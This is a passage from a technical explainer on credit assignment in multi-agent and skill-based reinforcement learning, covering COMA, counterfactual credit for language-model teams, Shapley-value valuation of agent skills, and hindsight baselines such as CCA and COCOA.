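Retreating is better than doing nothing but worse than what the soldier usually does. Attacking scores 5 higher in both columns, so both rules favour it. But if the soldier always attacked, the COMA baseline would be 10 and its credit would be zero, because COMA measures only the value of its choice of action. Removal measures the value of having the soldier there, so it would still reflect how much the team depended on it.

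*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that subtracting COMA's baseline adds no bias to training, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. On average, COMA did significantly better than other methods that train a policy together with a critic. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the full state of the game.

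COMA doesn't always perform best, though. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Balachandar, Dieter and Ramachandran, 2019) tested it in a soccer game with three players a side, and the two best teams used other training methods.

### Teams of language models

COMA needs a list of possible actions, but a language-model agent's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. These agents also often work in sequence, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. Changing one message changes the later ones, so it no longer makes sense to hold the other agents' actions fixed. Three methods from 2026 deal with this in different ways.

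In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO), Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's contribution by removing it. They train two agents on maths problems, a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score from the question alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the pair's result with its own solo result.

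With GRPO training, CCPO beat shared credit by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AMC23, a much smaller set, its results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. The evidence for better training is weak because each figure comes from a single training run and CCPO used more computation. There is better evidence that the Solver used the Thinker's work. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested.

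C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, returns to the point where an agent wrote its message, keeps everything before it unchanged, and has the same agent write several alternatives. The later agents then continue from each message to the end, as many times as the budget allows. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the others. This is similar to COMA's comparison, but C3 samples messages rather than listing them all, and it uses actual runs rather than a critic's estimates.

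Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two by comparing its ranking of alternative messages with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per message. C3's ranking used only four continuations and had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A ranking from a second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was near the ceiling for this test. The ranking from a critic trained on C3's data had a correlation of 0.29.

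C3 also trained better teams, although the gain depended on the setting. With answers limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for shared credit, averaged over five training runs. In a separate comparison with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, C3 reached 89.5%, and shared credit reached 89.0% before its training became unstable. Some of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly.

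Replaying also ranks messages unreliably when the choice of message hardly affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two but only 0.01 for a chain of ten, in which the first agent only restated the problem. In the chain, the noise was roughly twice as large, but the true differences between the alternatives had almost vanished.

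COSAC avoids replaying runs for a score. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, define the credit for the $k$-th agent in a sequence as the expected score just after it acts minus the expected score just before:

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}]$$

The later agents respond to what the $k$-th agent did, so its credit includes its influence on them. To estimate this credit with little computation, COSAC fits a regression that predicts the score from the agents' actions in a batch of ordinary runs. It then samples alternative continuations from the later agents and scores them with the regression. The simplest regression adds one term for each agent, so it fails when the score depends on a combination of actions. In a game where two agents win only if their choices are both odd or both even, adding terms for pairs of actions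 raised the share of variance that the regression explained from 18% to 64%.

In simulated teams of 16 agents where the exact credit was known, COSAC's mean squared error was about one-thirtieth that of shared credit and about half that of C3. With two agents, however, teams learned slightly better with shared credit than with COSAC. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a team of four language models on ten programming tasks. The average score during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared credit, but one task produced 81% of the gain, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). Both methods ended at the same score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so at best COSAC helped the team learn faster.

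The most efficient method depends on whether tokens or score evaluations are more limited. C3 used 37% fewer tokens than a critic-based method in the 2,048-token comparison because it rewrites only the messages after the point of change, but it needs a score for every continuation. When Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of score evaluations in their simulated teams, C3 learned worse than shared credit at every team size because it had fewer updates left for training.

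### From team members to skills

C3's procedure would work for a skill if the learner stopped a run just before retrieval, swapped one skill for another and continued from there several times. Everything else that affects the rest of the run must be the same each time, including the agent's memory and the skill library. This is easy in a text game that can restart from any point, but much harder if the agent has already sent an email or changed a live database. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee for cases where such hidden state can't be restored.

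A skill changes the agent's next action, which changes what the agent sees and possibly which skills it retrieves later. As in sequential teams, these later changes are part of the effect, so the comparison should let them happen and hold fixed only what came before.

A skill's text stays the same over many runs, so the learner can pool all of them to evaluate the skill, as long as the policy and the rest of the library don't change. This is an advantage over an agent's message, which usually appears in only one run, so C3 has to sample several continuations to evaluate it.

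Factoredness applies less well to skills, because a skill makes no choices. An agent that gets low credit can try something else next time, but a written instruction stays the same until someone edits it. COMA's baseline doesn't work for skills either, because a fixed text has only one possible "action". Its credit would always be zero, as for the soldier who always attacks.

Other parts of the system make the choices. The retriever picks a skill, the policy decides whether to follow it, and the editor decides what it contains. COMA's comparison with alternative actions makes sense for each of them. The retriever's alternatives are the other skills it could have picked, and the editor's are other drafts of the same skill. The proof of factoredness applies to an editor if its baseline is an empty slot or a neutral text, because the editor can't change either one. The skill's previous version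 is a safe baseline for a single edit but not for a series, because the editor will have written the later baselines itself.

Whether removal is the right comparison also depends on what the credit is for. Chen and colleagues criticise removal as a way of training agents because it measures the value of an agent's presence, which adds the same amount to the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point. The order of the messages stays the same, but a poor message can still get positive credit if it is better than silence. The value of a skill's presence is the right measure for a learner deciding whether to keep the skill, as long as the comparison includes whatever would replace it.

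## Dividing credit among skills that work together

Leave-one-out credit, the fall in score from removing one skill, is misleading when skills duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks without skills P and Q and 70% with both, so the pair adds 30 percentage points. P and Q might be redundant, so that either one alone is enough to reach 70%. Or they might be complementary, so that neither helps without the other, like a skill for exporting a table and a skill for reading the exported file.

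| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither skill | 40% | 40% |
| Success with P only | 70% | 40% |
| Success with Q only | 70% | 40% |
| Success with both | 70% | 70% |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | 0 pp | 30 pp |
| Sum of the two credits | 0 pp | 60 pp |

In the redundant pair, removing either skill alone doesn't lower performance because the other is still there, so each gets zero credit. A learner that deleted every zero-credit skill in one pass would delete both and fall back to 40%. In the complementary pair, removing either skill loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for all of it and the credits sum to twice the gain. Lenat's tournament win with EURISKO was also a complementary case.

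Testing each skill by itself makes the opposite mistakes. Each redundant skill would get 30 points and each complementary skill would get none.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value combines the two tests. It adds the skills one at a time, credits each with the change in score when it enters, and averages these changes over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley developed it in the early 1950s as a way to value each player's position in a cooperative game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are skills and a coalition is any combination of them. For $n$ skills, the value of skill $i$ is

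$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^\pi) \right]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$. $S_i^\pi$ is the set of skills that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when the agent has only the skills in $S$. Each bracket is therefore the effect of the skill as defined earlier, with a different set of other skills present. P and Q have only two orders:

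| Order | Redundant pair: P, Q | Complementary pair: P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 30, 0 | 0, 30 |
| Q, then P | 0, 30 | 30, 0 |
| Average | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

Many orders put the same set in front of a skill, so one can also sum over sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

With three skills, the weight is 1/3 for a skill entering first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it enters second, and 1/3 for entering last, so a skill is equally likely to enter at any position.

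The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties. The credits add up to the total gain. Two skills that always add the same amount get the same credit. A skill that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is the sum of two scores, a skill's credit is the sum of its credits for each, so its credit over a mixture of tasks is the average of its credits on the individual tasks.

These properties don't settle what counts as a separate skill. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values as explanations of a model's predictions, with the model's inputs as the players. It shows that adding a copy of one input changes every input's credit, even though the predictions stay the same. Similarly, if the learner adds a copy of Q to the library, the agent still succeeds on 70%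 of tasks, but the credit changes. If P and Q are complementary, P's value rises from 15 to 20 points, while Q and its copy get 5 each. If P and Q are redundant, all three skills get 10 points each, so Q and its copy together get 20 points, compared with 15 for Q alone before.

### Why an exact division cannot guide deletion

Giving each skill 15 points divides the gain exactly, but the learner cannot use these values to decide what to delete. Deleting one of the redundant skills would lose no points, whereas deleting either complementary skill would lose all 30. Leave-one-out credit distinguishes these cases, as long as the learner measures it again after each deletion. Once P is deleted, Q's leave-one-out credit rises from 0 to 30, so the learner keeps Q.

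Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this problem in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, where the players are pieces of training data and the aim is to keep the best ones. In their example, three parties each hold data, and a balanced test set draws on three sources. In the first case, each party has data from a different source, and any two parties together score 2/3. In the second case, parties 1 and 2 both have data from the same two sources, and party 3 has data from the remaining one. Parties 1 and 2 together still score 2/3, but parties 1 and 3 score 1. Every party's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so the values cannot show that parties 1 and 3 are a better choice than parties 1 and 2 in the second case.

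Wang and colleagues show that such a pair of situations exists for any list of Shapley values and any two sets being compared. Without further assumptions about the score, a rule that uses only the values has no better worst-case guarantee than guessing. They extend the result to leave-one-out credit, which measures how much the score drops when one item is deleted but can't determine the drop when two are deleted.

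Shapley values do pick the best set under some conditions. One is that the items fall into a good and a bad group, and swapping a bad item for a good one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the set. Another is that the score always rises with the sum of the items' fixed individual contributions, even if the gains diminish. A learner can therefore use Shapley values more safely to remove bad skills than to choose among near-duplicates.

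### Counting and sampling combinations

Computing the exact Shapley value requires a score for every combination of skills, and each additional skill doubles the number of combinations. The six skills that SkillForge puts in context have 64 combinations, ten skills have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Each score is an average over many runs.

The usual shortcut is to sample some orders at random. For each order, the learner starts with no skills and adds them one by one, which takes $n+1$ scores and gives one sample of every skill's contribution. The samples vary a lot when skills interact. For each skill in the redundant pair, a sample is either 0 or 30, so an average over 12 random orders has a standard error of about 4 points even if every score is exact.

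Sampled credits also add up to the total gain, whether or not they are accurate, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once and so cancels. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a test in which the sampled credits of a team of agents summed to 0.2239, matching the team's total to four decimal places. The paper uses this match only to check that the program was consistent. Its evidence of accuracy comes from a separate comparison with exact Shapley values.

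### What the parts of one skill are worth

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley value within a single written skill. Its method, SkillSV, divides the text into units, such as a rule, an example or an attached script. The skill's opening description, which triggers its use, always comes first, and SkillSV values it separately.

Deleting units at random can leave a broken document, such as one that tells the agent to run a missing script. SkillSV therefore records which units depend on which others and scores only combinations that include everything their units depend on. It also adds a section's units consecutively where possible, so that it doesn't evaluate a unit against fragments of several unfinished sections.

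For a skill with 50 units, scoring 10 orders on 40 tasks with two ways of removing text would take 40,800 runs. SkillSV instead uses eight randomly chosen tasks for each order. It tests every combination along that order on the same eight tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel. SkillSV also stops adding units when the score comes within 5 points of the full skill's, and gives the remaining units zero credit for that order. By Li and colleagues' formula, these changes reduce the total to about 1,900 runs.

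The first test of SkillSV used artificial skills whose units had known roles, including a redundant pair, a complementary pair, a harmful unit and a useless one. SkillSV recovered all the roles, while leave-one-out credit gave the redundant pair zero and counted the complementary pair's gain twice. A real spreadsheet skill also contained a redundant pair. Removing either unit alone hardly changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

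They then valued four real skills with 16 to 49 units each, using 12 orders per skill and the language model GPT-5.5 with its weights fixed. The tasks were maths questions, questions about office documents, spreadsheet editing and ALFWorld. The gain in this table is the full skill's score minus the score with only the opening description:

| Tasks | Measured gain | Sum of SkillSV values | Sum of leave-one-out credits |
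|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +15.0 pp | +14.6 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Office documents | +19.8 pp | +18.8 pp | +87.5 pp |
| Spreadsheets | +50.0 pp | +47.9 pp | −50.0 pp |
| ALFWorld | +5.0 pp | +5.2 pp | −50.0 pp |

Sampled Shapley values automatically sum to the gain, apart from the effects of early stopping and of using a few tasks at a time. The match between the first two columns therefore can't show that any individual unit has the right value, although Li and colleagues take it as evidence that SkillSV is faithful.

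The leave-one-out totals are also noisy, which makes the principle look worse than it is. All four are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that the test scored each removal on only eight tasks. If so, one task would change a unit's credit by 12.5 points, and the noise would build up when dozens of credits were added together. The 95% interval for the maths skill's total ran from −125 to +87.5 points.

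Deleting units is a better test. Li and colleagues removed units in order from lowest value to highest and measured success on held-out tasks. Over the whole sequence, SkillSV's ranking preserved more of the score than three alternatives. The area under the score curve was 0.026 larger than with leave-one-out credit, 0.049 larger than with a language model's judgement and 0.082 larger than with a random ranking, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero.

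They also gave SkillSV's values to an editor with instructions to shorten each skill. The new versions averaged 69% of the original length, and the average score fell by 1.3 points. The ALFWorld skill shrank to 42% of its length, and its score fell by 1.6 points. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the interval for the maths skill ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8, so the results don't justify calling the compression lossless. They also compared the shortened skills only with the originals, so the same editor might have done as well without the values.

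### Separating content from length

SkillSV can also replace missing units with neutral text of equal length, as in the earlier comparison for the microwave skill. A unit's value with padding measures the effect of its content, and its value with plain deletion measures its net effect. The difference between the two is how much its length lowers performance.

Suppose a unit is worth 5 points when measured by padding and 2 when measured by deletion. Its content is useful, but its length takes away 3 points, so the editor should shorten it. If the values were 1 and −2, deleting the unit would be better unless the editor could keep its content in far fewer words.

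Li and colleagues ran both versions only for the office-document skill, where length had a measurable effect, though much smaller than the total effect of deletion. The calculation assumes that the placeholder affects the agent only by taking up space. If the placeholder also confuses the agent, the removed text will appear more valuable than it was.

### Exact values for short skills

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact values for the steps of three short skills: filling in offer letters (10 steps), repairing factory schedules (9 steps) and turning written dialogue into a graph (11 steps). This required scoring 1,024, 512 and 2,048 versions of the skills, respectively. The agent attempted three task instances with each version, so valuing the 30 steps took more than 10,000 runs.

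Leave-one-out credit and testing each step alone both produced many ties, whereas the Shapley values separated the steps. When Liu and colleagues removed steps from the highest-ranked down, success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. But this test favours the Shapley value, because after each removal they averaged success over every version without the removed steps, including versions that lacked many others, and the Shapley value averages over the same versions. A user who deletes one step from a complete skill needs to know only how success changes when all the other steps stay in place.

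The highest-valued steps usually connected a condition to an action. In the scheduling skill, a block of code that specifies when the agent should consider another machine had a value of 11.6 points. In the offer-letter skill, a sentence that gives the cause of a formatting problem (spell-checking or Word's internal file structure) but no instruction for the agent had a value of −1.9 points. With only three task instances, that value is too small to show that the sentence does harm in general.

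For longer skills, Liu and colleagues propose BAES, a sampling method that reuses earlier scores. Any two scored versions that differ in one step give a sample of that step's contribution. BAES therefore looks for new versions that differ in one step from many already scored ones, especially where the samples so far are few or vary widely. In a pilot on a ten-step skill, BAES got 206 such comparisons from 99 versions, while random orders gave 115 different ones. Its estimates were also closer to the exact values when few versions were scored. Because BAES deliberately samples some regions more than others, its estimates are biased, and Liu and colleagues recommend them for ranking steps.

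They also warn that when each step of a procedure needs the one before, removing a middle step can break the whole procedure. The step then gets a high value because the procedure can't skip it, even if the step is badly written.

### Combinations the agent would never meet

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it averages over situations that never arise. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Some ways of calculating Shapley values change the third input alone, so they run the model on impossible data. The resulting outputs affect how much credit each input gets but don't show how the model handles real cases. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise attributes misleading Shapley values partly to sets of inputs that the calculation should have excluded.

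SkillSV excludes broken skills, which are the clearest counterpart of impossible data. Li and colleagues argue that scoring a document with missing scripts and undefined terms would measure how well the agent copes with malformed instructions. But even a readable combination can be one the agent never encounters. In normal use, the agent gets all 25 units of the office-document skill, whereas a unit's value is averaged over combinations that typically lack about half of the other units.

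Which combinations of units matter depends on the decision. To decide whether to delete one unit, the learner needs only the full skill's score and its score without that unit. To cut a skill to half its length, the learner needs to know how units work in much smaller combinations, because the agent will be using one of those afterwards. SkillSV's advantage in the deletion test, which covered every length, fits this second use. For a library, the combinations that matter are the ones the retriever supplies. If it always supplies six skills, an average over sets of one or two has little relevance to the agent's work.

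Excluding combinations also changes how SkillSV divides the credit. Suppose a rule tells the agent to run a script, and together they add 30 points. The script adds nothing without the rule, and SkillSV never scores the rule without the script. The script must therefore be added first, so it gets 0 and the rule gets all 30. The ordinary Shapley value would give each 15. A learner that deleted the script because it got 0 would lose all 30 points. SkillSV's deletion test avoids this by removing a unit together with everything that needs it.

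The result even depends on how the program draws valid orders. Li and colleagues give an example with units x, y and z, where y needs x. The valid orders are xyz, xzy and zxy. Their program picks at random among the units that can come next, so it draws zxy half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Suppose x and z are redundant and either adds 30 points. This method gives each a value of 15. If all three orders were equally likely, x would get 20 and z would get 10. Li and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and make the choice of orders part of the definition, so their values are comparable only when the same procedure produced them.

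### Useless skills in an improving library

In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the skills in a growing library contribute. They studied MemSkill, an agent that uses skills to decide what to store in its memory and later uses that memory to answer questions. MemSkill keeps a new skill if the average reward is higher with the new library than with the old one.

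In one such decision, the reward rose by 0.6 points and MemSkill accepted a skill for recording people's preferred activities. Zhao and colleagues then measured leave-one-out credit for every skill on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, using the same 314 questions each time:

| Skill | Credit before the addition | Credit after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Insert new memory | +6.1 pp | +8.4 pp |
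| Delete memory | +3.5 pp | −1.1 pp |
| Capture contextual relationships | +1.4 pp | +2.9 pp |
| Capture temporal details | −1.0 pp | −0.2 pp |
| Capture activity preferences (new) | – | −0.5 pp |

The new skill made no detectable contribution, and the insert skill accounted for most of the gain. The insert skill's credit also depended on the other skills present, falling from 8.4 to 1.8 points when Zhao and colleagues removed the skill for contextual relationships. They use the term "coalition pollution" for keeping useless or harmful skills because an overall gain hides their effect.

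They also prove that two library scores can't be used to detect this problem, even if both are exact. If adding a skill raises the score by 2 points, that difference measures the new skill's contribution to that library, but an older skill may still be lowering the score by 3.

The audit is less conclusive about whether any skill actually did harm. It could measure each skill's contribution only to within about 4 points, and only insert's credit was clearly different from zero, so the negative credits in the table may all be noise. In another test, Zhao and colleagues compared the library before and after the last stages of training. The later additions lowered scores by 3.5 points on LoCoMo and 3.1 on HotpotQA, which has questions that need facts from several documents, but raised them by 2.5 on another set of conversations. The average loss of 1.4 points suggests that some accepted skills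 did harm, but not which ones.

### Accepting skills by removing groups

Zhao and colleagues estimate that useful Shapley values would take hundreds of sampled orders per skill, too many for every decision about the library. Their selection rule, Coalition-Aware Skill Selection (CASS), instead removes small random groups from the full library. For a library $L$ and a removed group $T$, it calculates the loss per skill:

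$$\Delta_T = \frac{v(L) - v(L \setminus T)}{|T|}$$

CASS averages this loss over the sampled groups and adds 0.2 times the library's reward during training. It accepts the new library only if this total is higher than for any earlier library. This takes eight extra evaluations per decision, or about 5% of a 20-hour training run.

Removing skills in groups can detect redundancy that removing them one at a time cannot. In the redundant pair, removing P or Q alone causes no loss, and removing both causes a loss of 15 per skill, so the average over the three removals is 5. In the complementary pair, removing either skill alone causes a loss of 30, and removing both causes a loss of 15 per skill, so the average is 25. Adding a useless third skill to the complementary pair lowers the average over all possible groups to about 16, so CASS would reject the third skill.

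However, the same formula can reject a useful skill. Suppose a library has one skill that raises success by 30 points, and a second would independently raise it by another 10. Adding the second skill lowers the average loss from 30 to 20 and raises the reward term by only 2 points, so CASS rejects it. The formula favours a high average contribution per skill rather than a high total.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CASS was much stricter in practice, accepting 1 of 12 proposed skills over three training runs, while MemSkill's usual rule accepted 6. On LoCoMo, CASS scored 56.6% and MemSkill 54.8%. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, CASS scored 83.2% and MemSkill 80.1%. The gains are modest, but they show that rejecting most new skills did not hold the agent back on these tasks.

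### Skills that stop helping in a new domain

A skill's contribution can also change from one task to another. The insert skill added 8.4 points on LoCoMo, but with the same library on HotpotQA its estimated effect was −3.5 points. The 95% interval for the HotpotQA estimate includes zero, so Zhao and colleagues describe a reversal in direction but do not claim significant harm.

A masking rule called u-SMCO finds such skills without the correct answers, using only some questions and documents from the new domain. For each skill, it rebuilds the agent's memory without that skill and checks how closely the stored memories match the questions in meaning. It masks the skill whose removal improves the match most, then recalculates the scores for the remaining skills and repeats until no skill's score is below a set threshold. Recalculating the scores allows a skill to stay if it becomes important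 after its duplicate is masked.

The match in meaning was a reasonable substitute for correct answers here. Ranking skills by this match had a correlation of 0.76 with ranking them by correct answers, compared with −0.18 for ranking them by the agent's own preferences. But the method works only for skills that write to a searchable memory.

Zhao and colleagues applied the masking rule to six trained libraries using 20 questions from HotpotQA. Scores rose in all six, by an average of 3.6 points for the libraries built with CASS and 7.2 for those built with MemSkill's usual rule. The masking rule masked insert in five libraries, which supports the reversal. But it also masked at least one other skill in each of those five, so the gains don't show how much harm insert did by itself.

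## Telling competence from luck

An ordinary baseline predicts the score from what the learner knew before acting, so it can't account for good luck revealed later. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a football match. Alice joins a game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her team-mate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal.

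Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Alice knew nothing about Megan beforehand, so she could only assume an average team-mate and an even chance of winning. Her baseline is therefore 0, and the win gives her an advantage of +1. A learner in her place would become more likely to repeat everything she did, including her mistakes.

In the long run these errors cancel. Alice will have weak team-mates about as often as strong ones, and after matches with weak team-mates, training will also wrongly discourage her good moves. But the more luck affects the score, the more matches this takes. A baseline that accounted for Megan's strength would be close to +1 for this match, so Alice's advantage would be close to 0.

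### What the baseline may know

Mesnard and colleagues' method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), lets the baseline use facts that the learner finds out only after acting. Let $x$ be everything the learner knew when it chose action $a$, $R$ the total reward from then on, and $h$ some facts from later in the run. The advantage is

$$A = R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, h]$$

The facts in $h$ must reveal nothing about the action:

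$$P(a \mid x, h) = \pi(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In other words, learning $h$ would not help someone who already knew $x$ guess what the learner did. Megan's strength meets this condition because she was equally strong whatever Alice did.

The proof is nearly the same as for an ordinary baseline. For given $x$ and $h$, subtracting the baseline changes the average update by an amount proportional to

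$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, h] \sum_a P(a \mid x, h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

If the condition holds, $P(a \mid x, h)$ equals $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ and the sum is zero, so the baseline adds no bias. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that the average squared advantage is never larger than it is with the ordinary baseline.

Here is an invented example in which the condition fails. Alice either passes or dribbles, with equal probability, and Megan is equally likely to be strong or weak. The team scores one goal if Megan is weak and Alice dribbles. A strong Megan adds three goals and a pass adds one, so the four equally likely totals are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The ordinary baseline is their average, 3 goals. A baseline based on Megan's strength is 4.5 if she is strong and 1.5 if she is weak. A third baseline uses only whether Megan scored. She scores in every match except the one where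 she is weak and Alice dribbles, so this baseline is 3.67 if she scored and 1 if she didn't.

| Match | Goals | Advantage, ordinary baseline | Advantage, knowing Megan's strength | Advantage, knowing whether Megan scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan strong, Alice passes | 5 | +2 | +0.5 | +1.33 |
| Megan strong, Alice dribbles | 4 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.33 |
| Megan weak, Alice passes | 2 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.67 |
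| Megan weak, Alice dribbles | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average for passing | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.17 |
| Average for dribbling | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.17 |

Training follows the difference between the last two rows. The first two baselines both correctly put passing one goal ahead, but the average squared advantage is 2.5 with the ordinary baseline and 0.25 with the one that uses Megan's strength. With the third baseline, dribbling comes out ahead, even though it produces one goal fewer. Alice's pass sometimes causes Megan to score, so if Megan scored, the probability that Alice passed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The baseline then subtracts part of the pass's own effect. A baseline that used the final number of goals would be even worse, because every advantage would be zero and Alice would learn nothing.

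Mesnard and colleagues also derive a correction that lets the baseline use facts influenced by the action. It multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a \mid x)/P(a \mid x, h)$. The correction works only if the facts never rule out an action the learner could have taken. That isn't true here, because Alice can't have passed if Megan didn't score. The correction can also add noise, so they focus on facts that need no correction.

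### Learning which facts to use

It is easy to pick a permissible fact in the football example, but CCA has to find such facts by itself. It trains four parts together:

1. The policy chooses an action from $x$.
2. A hindsight network reads the whole run, including what happened after the action, and condenses it into a set of numbers, $h$.
3. A value network predicts $R$ from $x$ and $h$. Its errors also train the hindsight network, so $h$ comes to contain whatever explains the result.
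4. An action predictor tries to guess the action from $x$ and $h$.

CCA penalises the hindsight network whenever $h$ helps the predictor. If $\hat P(a \mid x, h)$ is the predictor's estimate, the penalty is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat P(a \mid x, h)}$$

The penalty is zero when the predictor guesses the action no better than someone who knows only the policy. The predictor is trained only to guess well, so it can't lower the penalty by guessing badly. The condition applies only to the action being credited, so $h$ may contain later actions as long as they reveal nothing about that action. The learner's later choices count as luck when crediting an earlier action.

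Mesnard and colleagues tested CCA in a small grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and gets 1 point in the third if it uses the key to open a door. In the harder version, all the apples in a run give either 1 point or 10 points each. An agent that collects every apple but ignores the key gets 10 or 100 points, so its ordinary baseline is 55. When it tries taking the key and opening the door, its advantage is +46 with 10-point apples and −44 with 1-point apples, compared with +45 and −45 without the key. If the baseline accounts for the apples' point value, the advantage is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

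A standard learner with an ordinary baseline needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while CCA learned to do so quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task perfectly. One version of CCA's hindsight network records which moments it draws on. These were mostly just after the agent had picked up an apple and hardly ever when it opened the door, which suggests that the network captured the apples' value but not the key's effect. In another test, each run mixed up to six tasks with delayed feedback and rewards between 2 and 100 points. CCA solved all of them within 500 million steps, whereas after 2 billion steps the standard learner had solved only the two with the largest rewards.

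CCA had trouble when there was little luck to remove. In a guessing game, the agent had to match a given number, and random noise changed its reward. It then received feedback that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. Ordinary training got much worse as the noise increased, while CCA was largely unaffected. But with hardly any noise, CCA's performance dropped because its $h$ still contained a trace of the action. It therefore attributed part of the reward to chance when the agent's choice had determined all of it. Weakening the penalty made this much worse. A learner could therefore rely on CCA most when luck is a large part of the score.

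### Weighing rewards in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) takes the opposite approach and uses exactly the information that CCA removes. If an action is more likely in light of what happened later, it was probably relevant to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the method comes in two versions, one that looks back from later states and one that looks back from the total reward. In the first version, the value of an action is

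$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{P(a \mid x, y_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, r_k \right]$$

Here $r(x,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $y_k$ and $r_k$ are the state and reward $k$ steps later. The original also discounts later rewards. The average is over runs in which the policy chose its actions as usual, so each run can also help estimate the value of an action the agent didn't take.

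Suppose an agent takes the key in 20% of its runs. Every run that gets through the door had the key, so the ratio for taking it is 1/0.2 = 5, and the ratio for leaving it is 0. The door is worth 1 point, and multiplying that by 5 in 20% of runs gives taking the key the correct value of 1. The apples are equally easy to reach with or without the key, so their ratio is 1 for both choices and they add the same amount to the value of each.

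According to *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method is unbiased if these probabilities are exact, and it learned faster than a basic method in several small tests. In practice, a network has to estimate the probabilities. Both versions did worse than CCA in Mesnard and colleagues' key-and-door tests and had difficulty even when every apple was worth the same. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities may be the cause.

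Looking back from states also causes a problem when a state reveals an action that made no difference to the reward. Say the agent picks a red or a blue cup at random and gets 1 point for delivering either. The final state shows which cup it has. After a red delivery, the ratio is 2 for picking red and 0 for picking blue, so picking red gets all the credit for a point the agent would also have earned by picking blue. The errors cancel over many runs, but each run credits only the action taken, which the method was meant to avoid.

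COCOA, which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?*, avoids this by looking back from the reward. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give its contribution coefficient, which in the notation used here is

$$w(x,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid x, a)}{P(u \mid x)} - 1 = \frac{P(a \mid x, u)}{\pi(a \mid x)} - 1$$

Here $u$ is the rewarding event, such as getting the point for a delivery, and the second form follows from Bayes' rule. The coefficient is zero if the action leaves the chance of the reward unchanged and −1 if it makes the reward impossible. It is therefore 0 for both cups. For the door's point, it is +4 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. The policy takes the key with probability 20% and leaves it with probability 80%, so the coefficients average to zero.

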